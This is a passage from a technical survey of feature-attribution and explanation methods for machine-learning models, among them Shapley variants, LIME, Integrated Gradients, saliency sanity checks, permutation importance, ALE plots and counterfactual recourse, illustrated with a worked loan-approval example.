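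*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that a surrogate network with the lowest possible error on its training records reproduces the exact-matching estimate, including its tendency to give every feature the same score. A surrogate therefore gives sensible answers only to the extent that something stops it from fitting those records perfectly, such as a limit on the network's flexibility or a penalty on complexity. Neither guarantees that the surrogate learns the true conditional average.

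Fitting a separate deep network to each subset of features has been too slow to be practical. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) instead uses TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN receives a table of examples and a new row, and predicts the row's missing entry in one pass. To value a subset, the researchers give it the training cases with only the features in that subset, along with the predictions that the model being explained made for them. TabPFN then estimates the prediction for the new applicant. The next subset needs a different table but no retraining.

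The researchers tested TabPFN on simulated data with eight features, 1,000 training cases and 250 predictions to explain, using a model with strong interactions. TabPFN was more accurate than the generative methods when the correlation between neighbouring features was 0.5 or 0.9. Methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were more accurate still, but the data were normal, and those methods got notably worse when the researchers switched to a different distribution. Across the simulations and five real datasets, TabPFN was the best method in most cases. When another method did better, usually a tree-based estimator on a model with abrupt jumps, the margin was small and TabPFN ran in a fraction of the time.

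TabPFN does not reduce the number of subsets, and Olsen and Christensen used small tables so they could evaluate every subset. TabPFN also does not change what the scores mean. Even with a perfect estimator, models A, B and C would all still get scores of 1/4 and 1/4.

### Compromises

Several researchers have looked for a value function that ignores off-data behaviour without giving credit to unused features.

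Yeh and colleagues began with a list of conditions. For example, the value of a subset should depend on both the model and the data distribution, and it should barely move when the model changes only where data are scarce. They argue that conditional filling-in fails this last condition too, because it can still depend on outputs in sparse regions. If the known values are themselves rare, every input that contains them is rare. They proved that only one value function meets all their conditions:

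v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

Here x′ is a fixed reference input and p is the density of the data, which measures how common similar inputs are. A spliced input with almost no density contributes almost nothing, however extreme the model's output there. On photographs from 50 categories, the density-estimating network also trained faster than a surrogate (74 seconds versus 2,976), but computing the scores for one image then took about 1,800 seconds with either.

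But the scores explain the product of the output and the density, which can be very different from the output. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) give an example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Two independent features each follow the standard normal distribution, so their joint density is proportional to exp(−x1²/2) × exp(−x2²/2), and the model outputs exp(x1²/2). The x1 terms cancel in the product, which then depends only on x2. Averaging Yeh and colleagues' rule over reference inputs therefore gives x1 a score of exactly zero, although it is the only feature the model uses.

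Yeh and colleagues' own image test is consistent with this. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the result fell. A smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. Their method had the smallest area when they measured the model's output multiplied by the density, at 0.207 against 0.270 for a fixed reference image without the density. The fixed reference image did better when they measured the output alone, at 0.504 against 0.549 for their method.

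Taufiq and colleagues keep the interventional rule but discard the unrealistic splices. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

where Z is a region that contains the realistic inputs. The program splices records as before, uses a trained classifier to decide which results fall inside Z, and averages the model's outputs over those alone. Behaviour outside Z then has no effect. They proved that, among filling-in rules with this protection, theirs draws substitutes from a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one. The analyst sets the size of Z. A larger region brings the scores closer to ordinary interventional ones and exposes them to more unusual inputs, while a smaller region gives more protection and lets correlations between features affect the scores.

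They measured this trade-off on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that returns the first. Interventional scores ranked the first feature higher for all 500 points. Conditional scores wrongly ranked the unused second feature higher for more than 30% of the points, compared with about 20% for the averaged version of Yeh and colleagues' rule and 4% for ManifoldShap. The researchers then made the function depend on the second feature as well, but only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. Interventional scores now ranked the second feature higher for more than half the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. It is debatable whether the interventional rankings are mistakes, because the altered function does use the second feature outside that region.

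ManifoldShap depends on having realistic splices to keep. There may be few when features are strongly correlated, and Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect what the model uses less accurately when the data occupy a thin or sparse part of the space. The lending records are an extreme case. If Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1), ManifoldShap discards every input that could distinguish the three models and gives each of them scores of 1/4 and 1/4, as the conditional rule does.

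*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) introduces neighbourhood Shapley values. Ordinary SHAP compares an applicant with everyone in the records, while this method gives more weight to records that resemble the applicant. It uses a factor exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the values being filled in and the applicant's own. Spliced inputs are more likely to be realistic when the substitute values come from similar people. An analyst can try several values of σ without running the model again, because only the weights change.

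The scores then explain only why this prediction differs from those for similar cases. They add up to the gap between the prediction and a neighbourhood average, so they shrink towards zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. They also become unstable where data are sparse, because a few records receive most of the weight. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues expect the method to stay near the data only if the neighbourhood is small enough and the data region is "to some extent coherent", with realistic inputs lying close to one another.

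In the lending records, however, the only alternative to (1,1) is the opposite corner, (0,0). Suppose the weights halve for each filled-in feature that differs from the applicant's. Model A's average output is then 4/5 with neither feature known, 1 with the job known and 2/3 with the account known. The job gets a score of about 0.27 and the account about −0.07. The program still runs the model on (1,0) and (0,1), though with less weight, and still gives the account a nonzero score even though model A ignores it.

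## Local approximations and gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also explains a prediction by looking at similar inputs, but it summarises the results with a simple linear model instead of Shapley values. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which works on any model that a program can query.

### Fitting a line around one input

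1. Make many altered copies of the input. In a photograph, this means greying out some patches; in a text, deleting some words; in a table, adding random noise to the numbers.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model to the predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most. Its coefficients are the explanation.

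The number of copies varies a lot. Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 per prediction.

LIME can expose a badly trained model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. In one message, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader of the explanation could see that the classifier would do badly on messages from elsewhere.

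However, many of the copies are off-data. Real photographs do not have patches greyed out, and adding noise to each number separately can create the same unrealistic combinations as splicing records. In the lending example with two yes/no features, LIME can distinguish model A from model C only by querying (1,0) and (0,1). If all four possible inputs get equal weight, the coefficients for job and account are 1 and 0 for model A, and 1/2 and 1/2 for model C.

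### How the width can reverse the answer

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and its score dips in the middle of the range (the figures are invented):

| Income | £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

To explain the score of an applicant who earns £30,000, let LIME use these five incomes as its copies. Because they are evenly spaced around her income, the slope of the fitted line is

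slope = Σ(w × d × score) / Σ(w × d²)

where w is a copy's weight and d is its income minus £30,000, in tens of thousands of pounds.

If σ is £10,000, the incomes of £20,000 and £40,000 get a weight of 0.37 each, and the two extremes get only 0.02. The slope is −0.025 per £10,000, so higher income appears to count against her. If σ is £20,000, the weights are 0.78 and 0.37, and the slope is +0.048. The sign changes at a width of about £12,000. Each line describes the model at its own scale, but an applicant who sees just one coefficient can't tell whether it applies to a pay rise of £1,000 or £20,000. (An anchor, by contrast, states which inputs it covers.)

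The same thing happens with real data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and found that a slight change in width could alter the coefficients considerably. A sharply curved model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a reasonable width is hard to choose without knowing the model's shape, and researchers have not agreed on a method. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user a measure of how well the line fits the copies. That would give some warning of a bad approximation, although a good fit to unrealistic copies is not very reassuring.

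### Gradients

The gradient requires no choice of width because it describes the effect of a vanishingly small change. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the output changes as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. The scores in the table come from the formula 0.5 − 0.1d + 0.05d³, whose gradient is −0.10 per £10,000 at £30,000 and +0.05 per £10,000 at £40,000. For an image classifier, one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and the results can be displayed as a picture called a saliency map.

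A gradient can be correct and still miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. More generally, Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient can be uninformative about predictions on nearby inputs unless something limits how steep and curved the function is.

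Calculating a gradient doesn't require off-data queries, but the result can still depend on off-data behaviour. Models A and B agree on every past case, yet their gradients are (1,0) and (0,1). They differ because a gradient describes how the output changes when one feature moves without the other, which never happened in the data.

### Integrated Gradients

To deal with flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that is meant to represent the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score of feature i is

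IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered, and the integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, x correctly gets a score of 1.

Completeness determines only the sum of the feature scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,3). The first feature is smaller all along the straight line between these points, so it gets the whole score of 1. If the features instead change one at a time and the result is averaged over both orders, as in a Shapley calculation, each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

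### What the baseline does

In the earlier linear lending model, a feature's score is again its coefficient times a distance, now measured from the baseline. For the woman earning £28,000, using the average applicant as the baseline gives her Shapley values, but a baseline of zero gives different scores:

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
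| Zero for every feature | +0.28 | −0.45 | +0.02 | −0.15 |

Her one year in the job counts against her if the baseline is the average of six years, but in her favour if the baseline is zero. The zero baseline would also give an applicant with no debt a score of zero for debt, even if the model accepted them because they had no debt.

For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. Black pixels in the photograph then equal the baseline and always get a score of zero. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) show this in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* with a picture of a ski mask, where the dark object itself gets little credit. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that there may be no baseline that suits every input and stays reasonably close to the data.

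The path is also a problem because it runs through inputs that may be nothing like the data. The path from a black image to a photograph passes through unnaturally dark versions of the photograph. One tenth of the way from the zero baseline to the woman's application, the input describes somebody who earns £2,800, owes £900 and has been employed for five weeks. A yes/no feature, such as having a permanent job, takes meaningless values like 0.1 along the way.

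Several research groups have therefore used image generators to bend the path towards realistic pictures. Kavak and Wachinger tested whether this helps, using three image datasets and two classifiers. The generator-based methods change the baseline as well as the path, so they also ran straight paths from the same baselines. With a diffusion model, the straight path was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a flow-matching generator, it was better in 10, worse in 13 and not detectably different in 25.

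The baseline mattered more. The table shows results from two tests that track the classifier's confidence. The deletion test replaces pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones, so confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test restores pixels in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
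|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight path | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Diffusion model, curved path | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Flow-matching model, curved path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random-noise baseline, straight path | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 random-noise baselines, straight paths | 0.090 | 0.458 |

This is a good reason not to rely on a single black baseline. It is weaker evidence that off-data inputs are harmless, because the tests themselves run the classifier on images with many pixels replaced by a flat colour.

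### Randomising the model

An edge detector uses no information about the model, yet it can produce a picture similar to a convincing saliency map that highlights a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes when everything the network has learned is gone cannot be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

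Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change at all when the weights were randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which contains the outline of the picture. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

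Later work mostly agrees, with one important objection. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. When it used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed. However, Kavak and Wachinger compared Guided Backpropagation's maps for the correct class with its maps for a randomly chosen wrong class and found a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. The method may find the object in a picture, but it does little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

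Some methods still fail the randomisation test, which shows whether a map depends on the model's weights but not whether the map is right. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were randomised. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.28 for its own method after randomising the whole network.

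### Planting a feature the model must use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built a test in which the correct attribution was known. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network could beat chance only by using this alteration. Unlike a rare hidden trigger, the alteration appeared in about half of the training images.

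Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. For these, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%. The methods, which also included LIME, plain gradients and GradCAM, often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead about why an image was classed as unmarked. The measure is strict, because small scores scattered over thousands of other pixels add up even if the watermark stands out clearly. Still, finding such artefacts is a main reason for using these methods. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method in a "dry run" on a model known to use a particular feature before trusting it on a real one.

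A newer benchmark, from *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), tries to avoid off-data queries. It uses images of artificial birds made of six parts, such as a beak and wings, and defines a part's true importance as the change in the model's output when that part is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the model has seen such inputs before. The benchmark also has versions for time series and tables, and the paper reports "significant limitations" in the nine methods tested.

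How much this counts against a method depends on whether the method is meant to measure the same thing. If either of two parts is enough for the decision, removing one part at a time gives both zero importance. Shapley values were meant to solve this "1 OR 1" problem. In the tabular version, the true importance is the effect of lowering a feature by one hundredth of its range, which is close to a gradient, so a correct Shapley value could differ from it widely. KernelSHAP also had only 25 samples in the image test, so some of its error may be sampling noise.

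### Small changes that stay near the data

One might expect two nearly identical applicants to get similar explanations if the model treats them alike. Many tests of this add random noise to an input, which can make it unlike real data. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) instead moved copies of each input about 5% of the way, by default, towards a real record from a nearby cluster. They discarded any copy whose predicted class changed and measured how stable the ranking of features was across the rest. This makes unrealistic inputs less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a mix of two real applicants may not resemble any real person.

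The researchers combined the rankings from Integrated Gradients and two related methods. They called an explanation robust if its average rank correlation with the explanations of the copies was at least 0.80 and nearby records also had stable explanations. They left out LIME and SHAP because earlier studies had found them unstable. On the Adult census data, 63% of explanations were robust, 30% were not, and the other 7% were uncertain because they were stable themselves but had unstable neighbours. Across eight datasets, the robust share ranged from 79% down to zero on a mushroom dataset that the networks classified perfectly. The robust share also depends on how the methods are combined. On a small cancer dataset, it rose from 62% to 100% when the researchers averaged the scores instead of the rankings.

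Unstable explanations sometimes coincided with doubtful predictions. On the census data, three networks of similar accuracy disagreed on 19% of the inputs with unstable explanations, compared with 6% of the other inputs. On a dataset of dried beans, the two rates were almost the same.

Stability alone is a poor guide to faithfulness, though, because a method that returned the same scores for everybody would be perfectly stable. In the curved lending example, a faithful gradient has to change sign between £30,000 and £40,000, because the model's response to income does. One measure described in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) partly allows for this by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output instead of the change in the input. But it would not help here, because the model's score falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 while the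 gradient reverses.

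## What-if analysis and counterfactual explanations

The simplest what-if analysis changes one feature of an application, leaves the others alone and records the model's output. If the woman who earns £28,000 wants to know how much her £9,000 of debt matters, the bank can run her application with debts of £0, £1,000, £2,000 and so on, and plot the scores as an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Every point shows the model's actual output, but some points may describe people who would never apply.

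### Partial dependence

Averaging the ICE curves of all applicants gives a partial dependence plot, a popular picture of a feature's typical effect. With N past records, its height at the value x of feature j is

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(record i, with feature j set to x)

To find the height at a debt of £100,000, the program gives everyone in the file that debt, including people who earn £12,000, and averages their scores. This average equals the interventional value of knowing only the debt, so it also relies on off-data inputs. In the lending example with two yes/no features, setting the job to 1 in every record produces (1,0) as often as (1,1). Model C outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other, which gives a height of 1/2, and half of the queries behind that average are for applicants who never occur.

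Permutation importance has the same weakness. It shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error grows. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy means running the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, as Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out. (They expanded the paper with Zhou in 2021, as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.)

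They tested the consequences on simulated data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1, so they should have tied. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from random forests and neural networks put them above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Without the correlation, the rankings were correct. The rankings from a plain linear model were correct in both cases.

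A smaller experiment showed why. The outcome depended only on x1, but x2 was closely correlated with x1, so the data lay along a diagonal and two corners of the x1-x2 square were almost empty. In those corners, a decision tree can only extend an average from one of the populated corners. Some trees in the forest extended the high corner and others the low one, so the forest's predictions there changed with x2 even though x2 has no effect on the outcome. When neural networks were trained on such data, their predictions differed more the farther a point was from the diagonal.

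The errors can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data, and it predicted prices well (R² of about 0.92 on test data). Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the mean squared error by about 220, while guessing the average price for every house would give an error of 84. When they instead converted the data to a normal scale, predicted the feature from the others and shuffled only the part left over, the increase was 0.72. Another method of keeping the shuffled values realistic still gave an increase of 54, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the method.

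SHAP had the same trouble with this model. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the property-tax feature got a score of 448, and one of the queries behind that score returned a price of −1000. The random forest in the same study was much less affected. A forest averages prices from its training data, so it can't predict outside their range, while products of features can grow without limit. But Hooker and Mentch's results show that a forest's milder errors can still rank the features in the wrong order.

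One remedy is to remove the feature, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. This avoids off-data queries but gives correlated features less importance, because the retrained model can use one in place of the other. The choice between shuffling and retraining therefore resembles the one between interventional and conditional Shapley values. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance scores of the two kinds often differ drastically when features are highly correlated.

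### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce the problem by making only small changes. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the method. For debt, it works like this:

1. Divide the range of debts into narrow intervals, such as £8,000 to £9,000.
2. For each applicant in an interval, run the model with the debt set to the top of the interval and again with it set to the bottom, and subtract.
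3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest debt to the debt in question, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, this gives

ALE(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the feature's lowest value to x. Nobody on £12,000 gets a debt of £100,000 unless their real debt is close to that.

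The subtraction in step 2 is needed to separate the effect of debt from the effect of income. People who owe about £9,000 may also have higher incomes than people who owe £1,000, so a plot of average scores at each debt level would stay near the data but mix the two effects. Comparing each person with a slightly altered copy of the same person holds income fixed.

Apley tested this on 200 points scattered close to a diagonal, with an outcome of x1 + x2². For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the ALE plots came close to the true line and curve. The partial dependence plot for x1 was much too high at low values because it included the tree's wrong predictions from a corner with no data. Over 50 neural networks trained on noisy versions of the data, the ALE plots were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were of little use.

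ALE is also faster than partial dependence, because it needs two queries per record regardless of the number of intervals. On census records of 30,162 people, an ALE plot took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence plot took about 9 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical plots there, so partial dependence isn't always wrong on real data.

An ALE curve is still easy to misread. The step from £0 to £1,000 comes from people with almost no debt, and the step from £50,000 to £51,000 comes from people with a lot, so unless the model is additive, the curve need not match what would happen to any one applicant. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two features with a correlation of ρ. The ALE curve for the first is the parabola ρ(x1² − 1), although the model has no squared term. Partial dependence gives a flat line at zero, which is also misleading because the feature matters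 a lot. Apley advises against reading either curve alone when features interact strongly. *RHALE* (2023) adds that any average effect can mislead if the effects on individuals differ.

Borgonovo and colleagues turned ALE into two importance scores and found that the scores also depended on the choice of intervals. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, one score gave a ranking far from the correct one, although "correct" here meant ranked by the information each feature adds to the others. A yes/no feature can't change by a small amount. The smallest possible step from (1,1) is to (0,1) or (1,0), so ALE has to query inputs outside the data in the lending example as well.

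### Searching for a different decision

A refused applicant may care less about a curve than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering in this form: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They treat finding such a statement as an optimisation problem. Among all inputs x′ that get the desired score y′, the program looks for the one closest to the applicant's real input x:

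min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far x′ is from the original. The program starts from a random x′ and adjusts it step by step to reduce the total. This is similar to training a network, except that the input changes while the weights stay fixed. The program then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

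The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of a record from the median. Without this scaling, £1 of income would count as much as a year in a job.

In the linear lending model, the woman scores 0.35 and needs 0.50. Suppose the deviations are £8,000 for income, £3,000 for debt and three years for time in the job (invented figures). Cutting her debt to £6,000 would raise her score to 0.50, at a distance of 1.0. Raising her income to £43,000 would also work, at a distance of 1.9, as would another seven and a half years in her job, at 2.5. The search therefore returns the change in debt alone. If the distance were the sum of the squared scaled changes, the nearest solution would be to earn about £2,950 more, owe about £2,080 less and stay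 in her job about ten months longer. Absolute distances tend to produce sparse explanations, such as the change in debt alone, which alter few features and are easier to follow.

Wachter and colleagues used a small network to show what can go wrong. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their entrance exam score, previous grade average and race (0 for white, 1 for black). They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. With unscaled squared distances, some of the answers set race to 0.9 or −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed the grade averages to −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With scaled absolute distances, it changed only the exam score for the three white students in their table, and only the exam score and race for the two black students.

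That last result is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Race did not appear in the explanations for the three white students, which came from the same network, so a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. An applicant can't use advice to change race, so a recourse program should keep race fixed, but doing so would have hidden the dependence from an auditor.

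### Nearest, found and plausible

A search like this can get stuck at a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result, which makes this less likely but doesn't prove that the result is the nearest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues therefore distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the nearest inputs with a different decision, from weak ones, which have a different decision but may not be the nearest. If £6,000 of debt is a strong counterfactual, every application closer to the woman's own is also refused. If it is a weak one, a smaller change might also get her the loan. Submitting the changed application to the model can confirm that it is approved, but not that it is the nearest one that would be.

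Being near is also no guarantee of being realistic. Limiting each feature to the range in the training data rules out a grade average of 8.4, but it still allows off-data combinations such as an income of £20,000 with a mortgage of £900,000. A stricter program can penalise rare combinations or accept only real records as answers. For a (1,1) applicant in the lending example, the stricter rule changes the explanation completely:

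| Model | Nearest input with a different decision | Nearest one that occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|
| A: job only | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| B: account only | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| C: both needed | (0,1) or (1,0) | (0,0) |

The unrestricted explanations distinguish A from B, but only by using inputs outside the data. The realistic explanation changes both features and, like the conditional Shapley values, is the same for all three models. It is more useful as advice, because a refused applicant at (0,0) who gets both a permanent job and an account will be accepted under any of the models, although she doesn't need the account under A.

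With images, the nearest counterfactual is often useless to a person. The search for it is almost the same as the one researchers have long used to create adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. DeepFool, for instance, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, which Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual "by a different name". The change may be too faint to see, in which case the user learns nothing they could recognise or act on, even though the explanation is true. Adversarial methods usually alter many pixels slightly, while explanations aim to alter a few features noticeably, but switching to a distance measure that favours fewer changes doesn't fully solve the problem. Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie just outside the space of real images, and conclude that counterfactuals won't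 be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe that space better.

### Editing an application and acting on the advice

A counterfactual changes some fields and holds the rest constant, which is easy to compute but often impossible for a person to do. Suppose the woman tries to raise her income to £43,000, which is enough for approval under the linear model if nothing else changes. She finds a better-paid job, but her time in the job drops from one year to zero. Her score is now 0.48, and the bank refuses her again.

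A change in one feature can also reduce the change needed in another. If she stays in her job and pays off £1,500 a year, her time there increases while her debt falls. She reaches 0.50 after about 19 months, having paid off around £2,400 instead of £3,000.

To allow for this, a program needs a causal model, which describes how an action changes each feature. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes one such approach, "consequential recommendations", which suggests actions such as changing jobs and works out their effects on all the features. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also argue that a person checking their file for mistakes doesn't need one. This is convincing for mistakes, since correcting a mistyped income doesn't change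 anybody's employment, but less convincing for advice about future behaviour, which they also list as a purpose of counterfactuals.

Recourse takes time, and the bank may retrain its model before the applicant returns. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it only just reaches the threshold. If retraining lowers every score by 0.02, the woman who cut her debt to £6,000 gets 0.48 and is refused. If she had cut it to £5,000, she would have had a margin of 0.05 and still been approved.

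A margin doesn't help if the new model uses different features. If the bank retrains on the same lending records and gets model B instead of model A, an applicant who followed A's nearest counterfactual and found a permanent job is at (1,0), where B refuses her. The more demanding advice to reach (1,1) would still have worked, because every model that fits the old records accepts applicants there.

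### When advice cannot be both stable and useful

Even if the model never changes, it may be impossible to give everyone useful advice without sometimes giving very similar people very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues proved this for any method that gives one number per feature. They read those numbers as a direction in which to change the input. (A counterfactual fits this description too, since x′ − x is a list of changes.)

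"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" defines an attribution method as recourse sensitive if it points everyone who can get a good enough result by moving at most a distance δ towards a change that achieves it. The attributions can be of any size as long as their direction is right. A method is robust if its output changes continuously with the input, without jumps. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, for every goal that depends only on the model's outputs there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

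The function f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Anyone with x below −0.25 has to move left, and anyone with x above 0.25 has to move right. In between, both directions work. The method's output must be negative on the left and positive on the right, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction, even though moving either way would have worked.

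SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, is continuous and gives 2x for this function, so it offers no help to somebody at x = 0. Integrated Gradients can point in the wrong direction. For a bell-shaped function with its peak at 0 and a baseline of 0, it gives a negative score on both sides of the peak. People on the far right who want to lower the output and follow this score would move back towards the peak.

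Nearest counterfactuals always give a valid direction when one exists, but that direction can change abruptly between similar applicants. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and accepts everyone else. An applicant at (0.01, 0) should move to (1, 0), while an almost identical applicant at (−0.01, 0) should move to (−1, 0). Both pieces of advice are correct, so the main harm is that the two may wonder why they were told opposite things. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that if the purpose is recourse, valid advice should take priority over robustness.

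They also tried the methods on a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, gradient methods and one version of LIME gave a usable direction for changing the pixels. For another, every method they tried, including SHAP, gave all the pixels the same score. Changing the photo according to those scores would brighten or darken it equally everywhere, or leave it as it was, so the contrast would not improve.

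The theorem doesn't apply to every model. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it, each refused applicant has exactly one nearest accepted input, and it moves smoothly as the applicant's features change. The linear lending model meets this condition. Adding a single squared feature can break it, so Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models used in practice.

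In ordinary accept-or-refuse decisions, the jumps occur only at inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual. These inputs have zero total volume, but they still matter because many people may be close to one. In the circle, for example, only the exact centre is ambiguous, but everyone near it has a neighbour who gets very different advice.

Fokkema and colleagues therefore suggest changing what the explanation contains. A method could list several or all of the directions that work, so that people near the centre of the circle would see most of the same options. It could also use more abstract features for which the model is simple. For the profile picture, it could replace the score for each pixel with advice to increase the contrast with the background. That advice is the same for every rejected photo, though the user still has to choose between a darker wall and a brighter lamp.

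## Tracing a decision through rules and logic

Logical tracing searches for feature values that keep a decision the same, unlike a counterfactual, which changes it. A decision tree is the easiest model to trace because anyone can follow the tests that led to its output.

### The path through a tree

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, uses a small tree with four yes/no features:

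- If x1 = 1, output x3.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, output 1.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, output x4.

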